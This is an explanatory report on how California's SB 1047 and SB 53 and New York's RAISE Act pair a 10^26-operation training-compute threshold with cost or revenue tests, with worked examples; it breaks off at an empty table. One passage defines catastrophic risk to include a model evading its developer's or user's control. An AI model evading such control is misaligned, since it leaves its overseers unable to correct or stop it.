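# Training-compute thresholds combined with cost or revenue tests in California and New York AI laws

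## The three laws and the two tests each one uses

A training-compute threshold limits a rule to artificial intelligence (AI) models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Three U.S. state measures combine such a threshold with a cost or revenue test. California's SB 1047 came first, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

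All three laws use the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), but their financial tests differ. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had a cost test, which was met if the computing power used in training was worth more than $100 million. SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act have a revenue test, which is met if the developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the control of the same owner. A legal definition that requires meeting both a compute test and a financial test is a hybrid trigger.

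SB 53 and the current RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

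### Training compute and the figure of 10^26

A developer trains a model by exposing it to a large body of data and adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Most of them are floating-point operations (FLOP), a standard way for computers to calculate with fractional numbers, so FLOP is the usual unit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of these processors about a year.

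FLOP is a total number of operations and is easily confused with FLOP/s, which is a speed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis written for legislators, defines FLOP as operations "per second" when it describes SB 1047. That bill set thresholds of 10^26 total operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for the computing clusters whose operators it meant to regulate. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

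Legislators use training compute because they want to identify risky models early, when capability is hard to measure. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute predict data better, in regular patterns known as scaling laws, and better prediction tends to bring greater capability. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test capability only once there is a model. Companies that rent out processors can check the compute figure independently. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler nonetheless call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and would leave the choice of safety measures to later evaluation.

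Another advantage they list is that a compute threshold already tends to spare small developers and cover rich ones, because the cost of compute rises in proportion to the amount used. If that is right, it is not obvious what a separate cost or revenue test adds.

SB 53 and the current RAISE Act count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on additional data), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Later training can therefore push a model past 10^26 even if the original run fell short, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Heim and Koessler argued against counting these later stages, on the grounds that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run and that downstream developers repeat it many times.

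Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold to American regulation. Companies developing models above it had to notify the federal government, share the results of adversarial testing, and report how they protected the model's weights (its parameters). President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Its legal effect is softer, in that a model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

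### What happens when a law joins two tests

SB 1047 combines its tests in the simplest way, by requiring a model to meet both. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed duties on the developer of a "covered model", which in the main case was a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. Requiring both narrows the law, because a model that misses either test falls outside it. The cost test would have excluded a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $80 million, and the compute test would have excluded one that cost $150 million but took only 8 × 10^25 operations. The binding test is whichever is harder to meet in a given case, and a change in the price of computing can change which one that is.

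A law covers more models if they have to meet only one of the two tests. Had SB 1047 joined its tests with "or", it would have covered both of those models. The EU act works partly in this way. According to the California committee's analysis, the European regulator may consider measures other than the 10^25 compute threshold, including the estimated cost of training, the size of the data set, the results of capability tests and the number of business users. Training cost can therefore help bring a model under the EU act, whereas SB 1047's cost test could exclude a model that met the compute threshold.

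SB 1047 had two pairs of tests, and meeting both tests in either pair was enough for coverage. The second pair applied to a developer who fine-tuned an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that the legislature passed that June, also had a second route to coverage, for models made by knowledge distillation. In this technique, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or on its outputs so that the smaller one has similar abilities. A model distilled from one that had met the 10^26 and $100 million tests counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million, with no minimum number of operations.

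New York also added a test for the developer, imposing duties only on a "large developer", a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Anyone who had trained a frontier model by the main route already met the spending requirement, since that model alone had cost more than $100 million. The requirement therefore mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

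A second test can also sort developers the law already covers, as in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The bill defines a frontier model by compute alone, as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. The revenue test then identifies the large frontier developers, who have additional duties. As Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, some duties therefore apply to developers regardless of revenue. Strictly speaking, only the upper tier of SB 53 has a hybrid trigger.

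### The four versions compared

New York adopted the same scheme in two steps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it through a chapter amendment. This is New York's term for a bill that the governor and legislators agree on when a law is signed and that later changes that law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with definitions that match California's almost word for word.

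| Version | Compute test | Financial test | What the tests attach to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | More than 10^26 operations; for fine-tuning a covered model, at least 3 × 10^25 | Training compute worth more than $100 million; for fine-tuning, more than $10 million | The model | Governor vetoed it; never became law |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; none for distilled models | Compute cost above $100 million; for distilled models, above $5 million; developer's total above $100 million | The model, with the total attaching to the developer | Governor signed it in December 2025; the 2026 amendment repealed it |
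| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | More than $500 million in group revenue in the previous calendar year, for heavier duties only | Compute: the model. Revenue: the developer and its affiliates | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

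Cooley describes large developers under the 2025 New York text as companies that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million overall, and says the text required annual audits. The version the legislature passed has neither the $5 million requirement for large developers nor the audit requirement.

The choice of financial test can change which duties a company has. Suppose a start-up has trained one foundation model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spent $150 million of investors' money on the training, and had $40 million in revenue last year. SB 1047 would have covered its model, and the 2025 RAISE Act would have made it a large developer with every duty in the act. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, it is a frontier developer in the lighter tier. If the same training had cost only $75 million, neither of the older texts would have applied, but the start-up's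 position under the two current laws would be the same. Now take a company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model, trained from scratch, took 9 × 10^25 operations. It has no duties under any of the four texts, because a company that doesn't meet the compute test isn't covered, whatever its revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written while New York's bill was still before the governor, similarly noted that a test of compute spending and a test of revenue could cover different groups of companies.

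The move from cost to revenue also means that a developer's status can change from year to year. Under SB 1047, the cost of a training run was set as of the day it started, so whether the run met the cost test would not change later. With a revenue test, a frontier developer can enter the upper tier without training anything new if its annual revenue rises enough, and leave if it falls.

### What coverage requires

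SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from models it uses internally. New York's amended act follows the same scheme but shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours and requires large frontier developers to register and pay for the office that oversees them. In both states, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, so the revenue test determines both who has the extra duties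 and who can be fined. SB 1047 would have gone much further by requiring a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training began, requiring yearly outside audits, and banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York is preparing to enforce its act. It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has since joined the two states with its own frontier-AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) discusses alongside theirs. These laws could be temporary, because in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

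### What the financial test might be for

The 2023 executive order used a compute test alone, so adding a financial test needs a reason. One possible reason is that if expensive models or rich developers are the dangerous ones, a financial test helps target regulation at them. Newsom disputed this in his veto message for SB 1047, warning that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous.

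Another purpose of the revenue test is to spare small firms. The findings at the start of SB 53 include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute test already excludes any company that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the revenue test helps only small companies that have trained a frontier model. According to the same findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and new legislation may then be necessary. This suggests that protecting small firms can conflict with targeting risk.

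The test may also have helped win votes. The Assembly committee lists raising SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

The thresholds will become outdated, whichever of these purposes legislators had in mind. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and they described reasons to change a fixed threshold in either direction. Lowering it would account for better algorithms, which achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Raising it, or adding another test, would exempt less wealthy developers who cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. A cost test and a revenue test respond differently to cheaper training, and it is unclear how long either one, paired with 10^26, will keep identifying the companies that legislators meant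 to regulate.

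## Working out whether a training run passes the cost test

The cost test in SB 1047 depends on what a training run's computing power would have cost to rent, which can differ a lot from what the developer paid. Salaries and data don't count. The California Legislature told developers to use their own reasonable assessment of "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Cloud compute is processing power rented by the hour in someone else's data center.

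A developer would have had to do the calculation in advance, because the bill's first duties applied before training began. It could have looked up the price on the first day of training but would have had to forecast the number of operations. The bill does not address what happens if a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and then extends it to 1.1 × 10^26.

### From operations to dollars

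Cloud companies charge for time on a chip, not for operations. The developer therefore has to convert operations into chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and multiply by the hourly price:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak is the highest speed the manufacturer specifies for the chip. Real training runs reach only a fraction of that speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

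Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. The H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format commonly used for training. At 40 percent of peak, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run needs about 69 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for nearly five months. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing time is worth about $139 million, so the run passes the cost test.

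The break-even price is $1.44 an hour. If chips rented for less than that, a run of this size would meet the compute test but fail the cost test, and SB 1047 would not have covered the model. Larger runs have lower break-even prices, such as 72 cents for 2 × 10^26 operations.

### The same run at 2026 prices

Nvidia's newer B200 chip peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the same format. At 40 percent of peak, 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours, and the break-even price is $3.24 per chip-hour.

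Rental prices in 2026 were well above both break-even points. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives one H100 price from completed rentals and another from advertised rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) compares several chips in a single price series, including the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey, includes the largest cloud companies' list prices. For the B200, the Ukrainian news report *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) cites Ornn and SemiAnalysis, two companies that publish rental indexes.

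| Chip | Price measure in 2026 | Source | Price per chip-hour | Value of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Completed rentals, October | EconoTimes | $2.74 | $190 million |
| H100 | Advertised rates, October | EconoTimes | $3.53 | $245 million |
| H100 | Google Cloud list price, July | IntuitionLabs | $11.06 | $768 million |
| H200 | Implied price, November | EconoTimes | $6.88 | $478 million |
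| B200 | SemiAnalysis index, December | Сизов | $6.62 | $204 million |
| B200 | Ornn index, December | Сизов | $8.92 | $275 million |

Every figure in the last column is above $100 million, so at these prices the compute test determines whether the bill would have covered a 16-bit run. The bill would also have adjusted the $100 million for inflation from 2026, but this makes little difference here. Using the newer B200 does not lower the valuation, because it does a little more than twice as much work per hour as the H100 but costs more than twice as much to rent.

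The H200 figure is oddly high. The H100 has the same peak speed but cost only $2.95 an hour in the same price series, which would put the run at $205 million instead of $478 million. The bill refers only to "cloud compute" and does not mention chip types. The most natural reading is that it means the price of the chip the developer used, but a developer could argue for an average across all chips, and one with H200s would have had a reason to do so.

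### Which price is the average one

IntuitionLabs found H100s renting for $1.38 to $12.29 an hour in July 2026. The same run would cost $96 million at the lowest price and $853 million at the highest. Developers can't just use the cheapest offer because the bill requires an average price, but it doesn't specify how to calculate that average.

The choice between the two October prices for the H100 changes the valuation by $55 million. The lower price comes from an index that gives more weight to rentals with higher volume. The higher one is the median of 36 listings from 34 providers, so a small provider's listing counts as much as a large one's. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly because they draw on different data and time windows, but a developer still has to choose between them.

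Composite price indexes also disagree, so using one doesn't solve the problem. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from the largest clouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting AI chips, online marketplaces and surveys of contracts. Ornn's December price for the B200 was 35 percent above SemiAnalysis's. Over the previous three months, Ornn recorded a 40 percent rise, while SemiAnalysis recorded a 20 percent rise.

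The length of the rental also affects the price. SemiAnalysis tracks rental terms from on-demand to five years, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*. A developer that needs 20,000 chips for five months will probably sign a contract, so a contract price would be a better guide to the run's cost than an hourly rate for a few chips. The bill also did not specify which rental length to use.

The start date is less open to argument, but it can matter as much. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's H100 rental price as $3.28 on September 7, 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Starting the example run in September instead of August would have added $41 million to its value. A developer could not have inferred the price of compute from the price of AI services, because chip rental prices and the prices of tokens (the units of text in which companies sell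 access to models) moved in opposite directions that year, as Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.

Most 2026 prices were so far above break-even that these choices would rarely have decided whether a 16-bit run passed, but they would have affected fines. For violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the value of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The maximum first fine for the H100 run would be $19 million at the completed-rental price and $25 million at the advertised price, so developers would have had an incentive to favor low prices even when their models clearly passed. The penalty clause also uses average cloud prices, but it does not mention the developer's own reasonable assessment, so a court could reach a different figure.

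### Owned chips, idle chips and number formats

Many large developers own their chips. If one calculates that its H100s cost $1.20 an hour, with the purchase price, electricity and staff spread over the chips' working life, its accounts would put the example run at $83 million. SB 1047 doesn't mention owned chips, but it requires a calculation at cloud prices, so the better reading is that the run counts as $139 million if the market price was $2 an hour. On this reading, a developer with a large discount from a cloud company would also have to use the market price. This makes the test harder to manipulate through accounting and treats developers alike whether they rent or buy.

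The cost of a run also depends on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. At $2 an hour, raising the share of peak performance from 40 to 50 percent cuts the cost of the example run from $139 million to $111 million, while a drop to 30 percent raises it to $185 million. A less efficient developer is therefore more likely to pass the cost test, even though the number of operations, and probably the resulting model, would be the same. A cloud customer pays for idle hours too, and there is no obvious way to price the operations without them, though a developer might object that idle hours are not part of the "quantity of computing power" used in training.

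The number format can matter even more. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100's peak speed roughly doubles if it uses 8 bits per number instead of 16. SB 1047 counted every "integer or floating-point" operation equally, whatever its precision. At the same 40 percent of peak, a run of 10^26 operations in 8-bit format would need half the chip-hours and be valued at about $69 million at $2 an hour, so it would meet the compute test but fail the cost test. In practice the saving is usually smaller, because developers keep some calculations in more precise formats and may achieve a lower share of the higher peak.

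For 8-bit training, the choice of price index could have decided coverage even in 2026. On B200s at 40 percent of peak, the run would be worth $102 million at SemiAnalysis's December price and $138 million at Ornn's. At their September prices, it would have been worth $85 million and $98 million, both below the threshold, so the developer would have had good reason to start training then.

### Which computing counts as training

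Developers and regulators can also disagree about which work to count. SB 1047 refers to a model "trained using" a quantity of computing power. It doesn't mention experiments, failed runs or synthetic data, or specify how to treat reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well.

The cost test probably doesn't count experiments. Before a large run, a developer trains many smaller models to compare methods, but the computing power used for them doesn't go into the final model. If a developer spent as much on experiments as on the final run, including them would double the $139 million.

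A failed run is harder to classify. Suppose a developer stops after 3 × 10^25 operations, discards the result and starts again. The abandoned work would cost about $42 million at $2 an hour, but it contributed nothing to the final model's parameters, so it is hard to count as computing power that trained the model. If the developer instead resumes from a saved copy, the operations before the save helped shape the model and should count.

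Synthetic data is text that one model generates for training another. The research group Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about 25 percent as much compute as the main training of phi-4, a model that relied on such data unusually heavily. A similar share would add about $35 million to the example run. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while Biden's executive order did not. SB 1047's wording could support either approach, though generating data is at least one step removed from training on it. It is similarly unclear whether to count the compute used to build reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that existing rules leave this compute out.

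Reinforcement learning matters most because it changes the final model's parameters and has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 took less than 10 percent as much compute as the main training of GPT-4o, its probable base model. For DeepSeek R1-Zero, the figure was about 20 percent. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of total training compute.

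Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. If both stages count as training one model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, worth $167 million at $2 an hour, and SB 1047 covers the model. But the developer might argue that the second stage is fine-tuning. The main run alone is worth $111 million but falls short of 10^26 operations, so it does not produce a covered model. The second stage wouldn't either, because the bill defines fine-tuning as adjusting an existing covered model or a derivative of one. Counting both stages fits the phrase "trained using" better, and SB 53 later required developers to add them together.

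Reinforcement learning can also count for more in the cost test than in the compute test. Much of the work is generating answers, which usually runs at a lower share of the chips' peak speed than ordinary training does. If the second stage in the example ran at 20 percent of peak instead of 40, the same number of operations would cost $111 million instead of $56 million.

### Who could check the calculation

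The price of computing power is the input that outsiders could most easily check. SemiAnalysis has maintained indexes of GPU rental prices since 2023, and CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, has announced contracts that will track another company's indexes for the H100 and B200. Traders will then have a financial reason to scrutinize those indexes. A regulator could compare a developer's chosen price with the indexes, but because the bill required only a reasonable assessment, it would be hard to fault a developer for using the lower of two respectable ones.

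Chip-hours are fairly easy to verify if the developer rents its chips, since the cloud company has the invoices. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. A developer training in its own data center has no cloud company to keep a second set of records. The number format, the share of the chips' peak speed achieved and how work was split between experiments and the final run appear mainly in the developer's own logs.

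Only developers of covered models would have had to commission yearly outside audits, so the audits would not have filled this gap. A company that calculated its training cost at $98 million and concluded it was exempt would not have had to file its reasoning with anyone. An employee who thought the figure was wrong could have told the attorney general, but the bill's protection against retaliation applied to developers of covered models, so the employee's protection might have depended on the disputed calculation.

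### The fine-tuning rule

The lower thresholds for fine-tuning a covered model were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, with cost again measured at average cloud prices. On H100s running at 40 percent of peak, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 an hour. The price would have to fall below 48 cents an hour before a run of that size failed the $10 million test. The compute test therefore almost always determined whether a run met both thresholds.

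Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold for fine-tuning from 2027 onward, but not the dollar minimum. The bill had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning in June 2024, according to that month's analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024). Legislators added one in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, presents it as permanent protection for people who adapt open-source models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that a person who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of compute would have had no obligations under the bill. At $2 per H100-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the agency could have cut the compute threshold to roughly a quarter of its original level before the dollar minimum began to exclude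 anyone.

Only a developer's own fine-tuning counted. If one company used 2 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an open model and an unrelated company later added another 2 × 10^25, neither became a developer under the bill. Companies might therefore split a run to avoid the rule. Calvin expected ordinary common-law standards to prevent that. The bill's definition of a "person" offers some support for his view, because it includes a group of persons acting in concert, so two companies that planned the split together could count as one developer.

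The August amendments also seem to have left some fine-tuned copies outside the bill's definitions. The original developer had some responsibility for "covered model derivatives", which in June included any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text kept that limit but added that the fine-tuning must have cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere required developers to test how later modifications could make their models dangerous.

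### The cost tests in the original RAISE Act

New York's legislature borrowed California's method in 2025 and settled some of these disputes. No developer had to apply New York's version, because a revenue test replaced it before the act took effect. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) reported the planned change within days of the governor's signature.

The New York State Senate's text defines "compute cost" as the cost of compute in "the final training run", which the person doing the training assesses at average published prices for cloud compute in the United States when training starts. This definition excludes experiments, abandoned runs and probably synthetic data, and it doesn't allow the use of lower foreign prices. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an online commentary on the bill, calls the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

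The pricing rule is generous but not entirely clear. "Published" prices could mean advertised rates, which were 29 percent higher than completed rentals for the H100 in October 2026, or could include a published index of completed rentals. The act also doesn't define a final training run. If a developer spends $150 million on the main run and $20 million on reinforcement learning, it could call the second stage the "final" run and count only $20 million. A court would probably reject a reading that made the test so easy to avoid.

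Most of New York's duties applied before deployment rather than before training. This made the cost test easier for developers, who could use records of a completed run instead of a forecast.

The main test used California's figures, but the minimum for distilled models was far lower, at $5 million. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the main test's compute threshold.

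Only the smaller model's training run counts toward that $5 million. Epoch AI points out that distillation also depends on the compute used to train the larger model and to generate the outputs the smaller one learns from. This uncounted compute can be most of the total. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the original's training compute. If a developer distilled a model trained with 10^26 operations in the same proportion, training the smaller model would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour, and the model would fall outside the act. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, training would cost $5.7 million, and the model would count as a frontier model.

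Only frontier models counted toward the $100 million total that made a company a large developer. A company could spend $90 million on each of five models trained with more than 10^26 operations and still have a total of zero, because none of them met the $100 million test for a single model. A company that only distilled other developers' frontier models, at $7 million each, would need 15 distilled models to reach $100 million.

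As introduced, the New York State Senate's bill defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total. Lawmakers later moved the $5 million threshold into the rule on distillation. The final text also exempted accredited universities doing academic research. It transferred a large developer's duties to anyone who acquired full rights to its model, so a company could come under the act without having trained a frontier model itself.

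### One developer under both laws

A hypothetical company trains three models on H100s, in 16-bit format, at 40 percent of peak throughput and $2 per GPU-hour. It trains a base model from scratch, fine-tunes a copy for scientific work, and then distills the base model into a small new model that is cheaper to run.

| Model | Operations in the run | Value of the run | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed |
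|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.1 × 10^26 | $153 million | Covered model | Frontier model |
| Fine-tuned copy | 3.5 × 10^25 | $49 million | New covered model | No separate rule for fine-tuning |
| Distilled model | 5 × 10^24 | $7 million | Not covered | Frontier model |

Both laws apply to the company, but they differ on the two smaller runs. SB 1047 had no rule for distillation, and the distilled model is far too small to meet the 10^26-operation test. New York's act had no rule for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned copy might still count as a frontier model if its training includes the operations that went into the base model, but a final run costing $49 million falls short of the cost test. The company is a large developer under the New York text because its total compute cost is at least $160 million.

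The results for all three models depend on the base model. If the company had trained it in 8-bit format at the same share of peak, the run would have been worth $76 million. SB 1047 would then not have covered the base model, and the fine-tuned copy would no longer have been a fine-tuned version of a covered model. In New York, the distilled model would also have lost its status because it would no longer have come from a frontier model, and the company's total would have fallen to zero. At $2.74 an hour instead of $2, the 8-bit run would have been worth $105 million, and both laws would have applied again.

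## Working out whether a developer passes the revenue test

The revenue test in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act removes the need for most of those calculations. A developer no longer has to price its computing power, and its accountants already produce a figure close to the revenue figure it needs. The developer applies the compute test first, because only a frontier developer needs to check whether its group's gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

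### Frontier developer status

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it "intends to use" as well as the compute it has already used, and the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. A developer therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a run that it plans to take past the threshold. SB 1047 left open the case of a developer that plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and later decides to extend it to 1.1 × 10^26. Under the newer wording, the most natural reading is that it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision.

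A canceled run is harder to classify. A developer that plans 2 × 10^26 operations and permanently stops after 5 × 10^25 has initiated the training of a frontier model but never produced one. The developer was probably covered during the run, but neither law specifies whether it remains covered afterward.

Neither definition has a provision that ends a company's status as a frontier developer. A company that trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and has trained only smaller ones since is still a frontier developer. But it has few duties for its smaller models, because the rules on transparency reports and incident reports apply to frontier models. California encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving other models.

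Companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The status of a company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it is less clear. Both laws count the original training run as part of a modified model's compute, so the fine-tuned model is still above 10^26 operations. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used". A company that added 10^23 operations to someone else's model used only a thousandth of the required amount, so it should fall outside both laws.

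The amended New York act no longer includes distilled models in its definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A company that only distills other developers' models therefore has no duties under the act unless one of its own training runs exceeds 10^26 operations.

### What counts as gross revenue

Neither law defines gross revenue. In ordinary usage, it is what a business takes in from customers before costs, so a company with $600 million in revenue exceeds the threshold even if it loses $2 billion. Money from investors and lenders is not revenue. Neither law limits gross revenue to AI products or to sales in the state, so revenue from advertising, cars or groceries anywhere in the world counts.

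AI companies usually announce an annualized run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rather than their revenue over the year. Suppose a lab's monthly revenue climbs in equal steps from $20 million in January to $60 million in December. Its run rate at the end of the year is $720 million, but it took in $480 million over the year and stays in the lower tier.

Sales through a partner can also change the result. If customers pay a cloud company $600 million for access to a lab's model and the cloud company passes on $450 million, the lab may have to record either amount under accounting rules, depending on which company counts as the seller. The word "gross" supports using the higher figure, but a lab that properly recorded $450 million could reasonably argue for using that figure.

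Sales within a group raise a similar problem. Suppose a lab's only customer is its parent, which pays it $200 million a year and takes in $350 million from outside customers. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million, but consolidated accounts, which cancel out sales between related companies, show $350 million. Both laws refer to what the developer and its affiliates "collectively had". That wording fits the consolidated figure better, because the group received only $350 million. A company whose financial year ends in June also has to rework its accounts for the calendar year, and a foreign one has to convert its revenue into dollars, though neither law specifies the exchange rate.

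### Which companies are affiliates

Both laws define affiliates by control but don't define control. Federal securities rules define an affiliate in almost the same words, and they define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, a contract or other means. A court could reasonably borrow that definition.

On that reading, a developer's affiliates include its subsidiaries, its sister companies, its parent company and the parent's own parent. If a lab with $40 million in revenue belongs to a retailer with $80 billion, the lab is a large frontier developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model. If the retailer instead owned 20 percent of the shares and held one of nine board seats, it would ordinarily not be an affiliate, and the lab would be in the lower tier. A minority investor with the right to appoint most of the directors would be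 an affiliate, because it could direct the company without owning most of it. Companies controlled by the same individual are also affiliates, so if one founder controls both a lab and a car company, their revenues count together.

The revenue test extends to affiliates, but the compute test does not mention them. If one subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used that much alone. New York's act addresses this by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's act does not define "person".

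It is also unclear when a takeover moves a lab into the upper tier, because the wording allows two readings. Suppose the retailer buys the lab in July 2027. If the test counts the 2026 revenue of the lab's current affiliates, the lab enters the upper tier on the day the sale closes. If it counts only companies that were affiliates during 2026, the lab has until January 1, 2028. The first reading is simpler and harder to exploit.

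New York will have some means of checking, because a privately held large frontier developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did so in the previous five years. But a company that concludes it isn't a large frontier developer files nothing, so the office would have to discover a mistake some other way.

### New York's exemption for universities

The amended New York act still exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share a computing center. SB 53 has no such exemption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

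The difference matters because a university's revenue from tuition, research grants and hospitals can easily exceed $500 million. If a private university in California with a $2 billion budget trained a frontier model, it would appear to be a large frontier developer, with the same duties as a commercial lab. A similar university in New York would have no such duties under New York's act as long as the work was academic research. If it licensed the model to paying customers, the exemption probably wouldn't cover that activity.

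New York's act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState suggests that this limit could help protect the act against a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits states' power to burden interstate trade.

### What each tier has to do

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
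|---|---|---|
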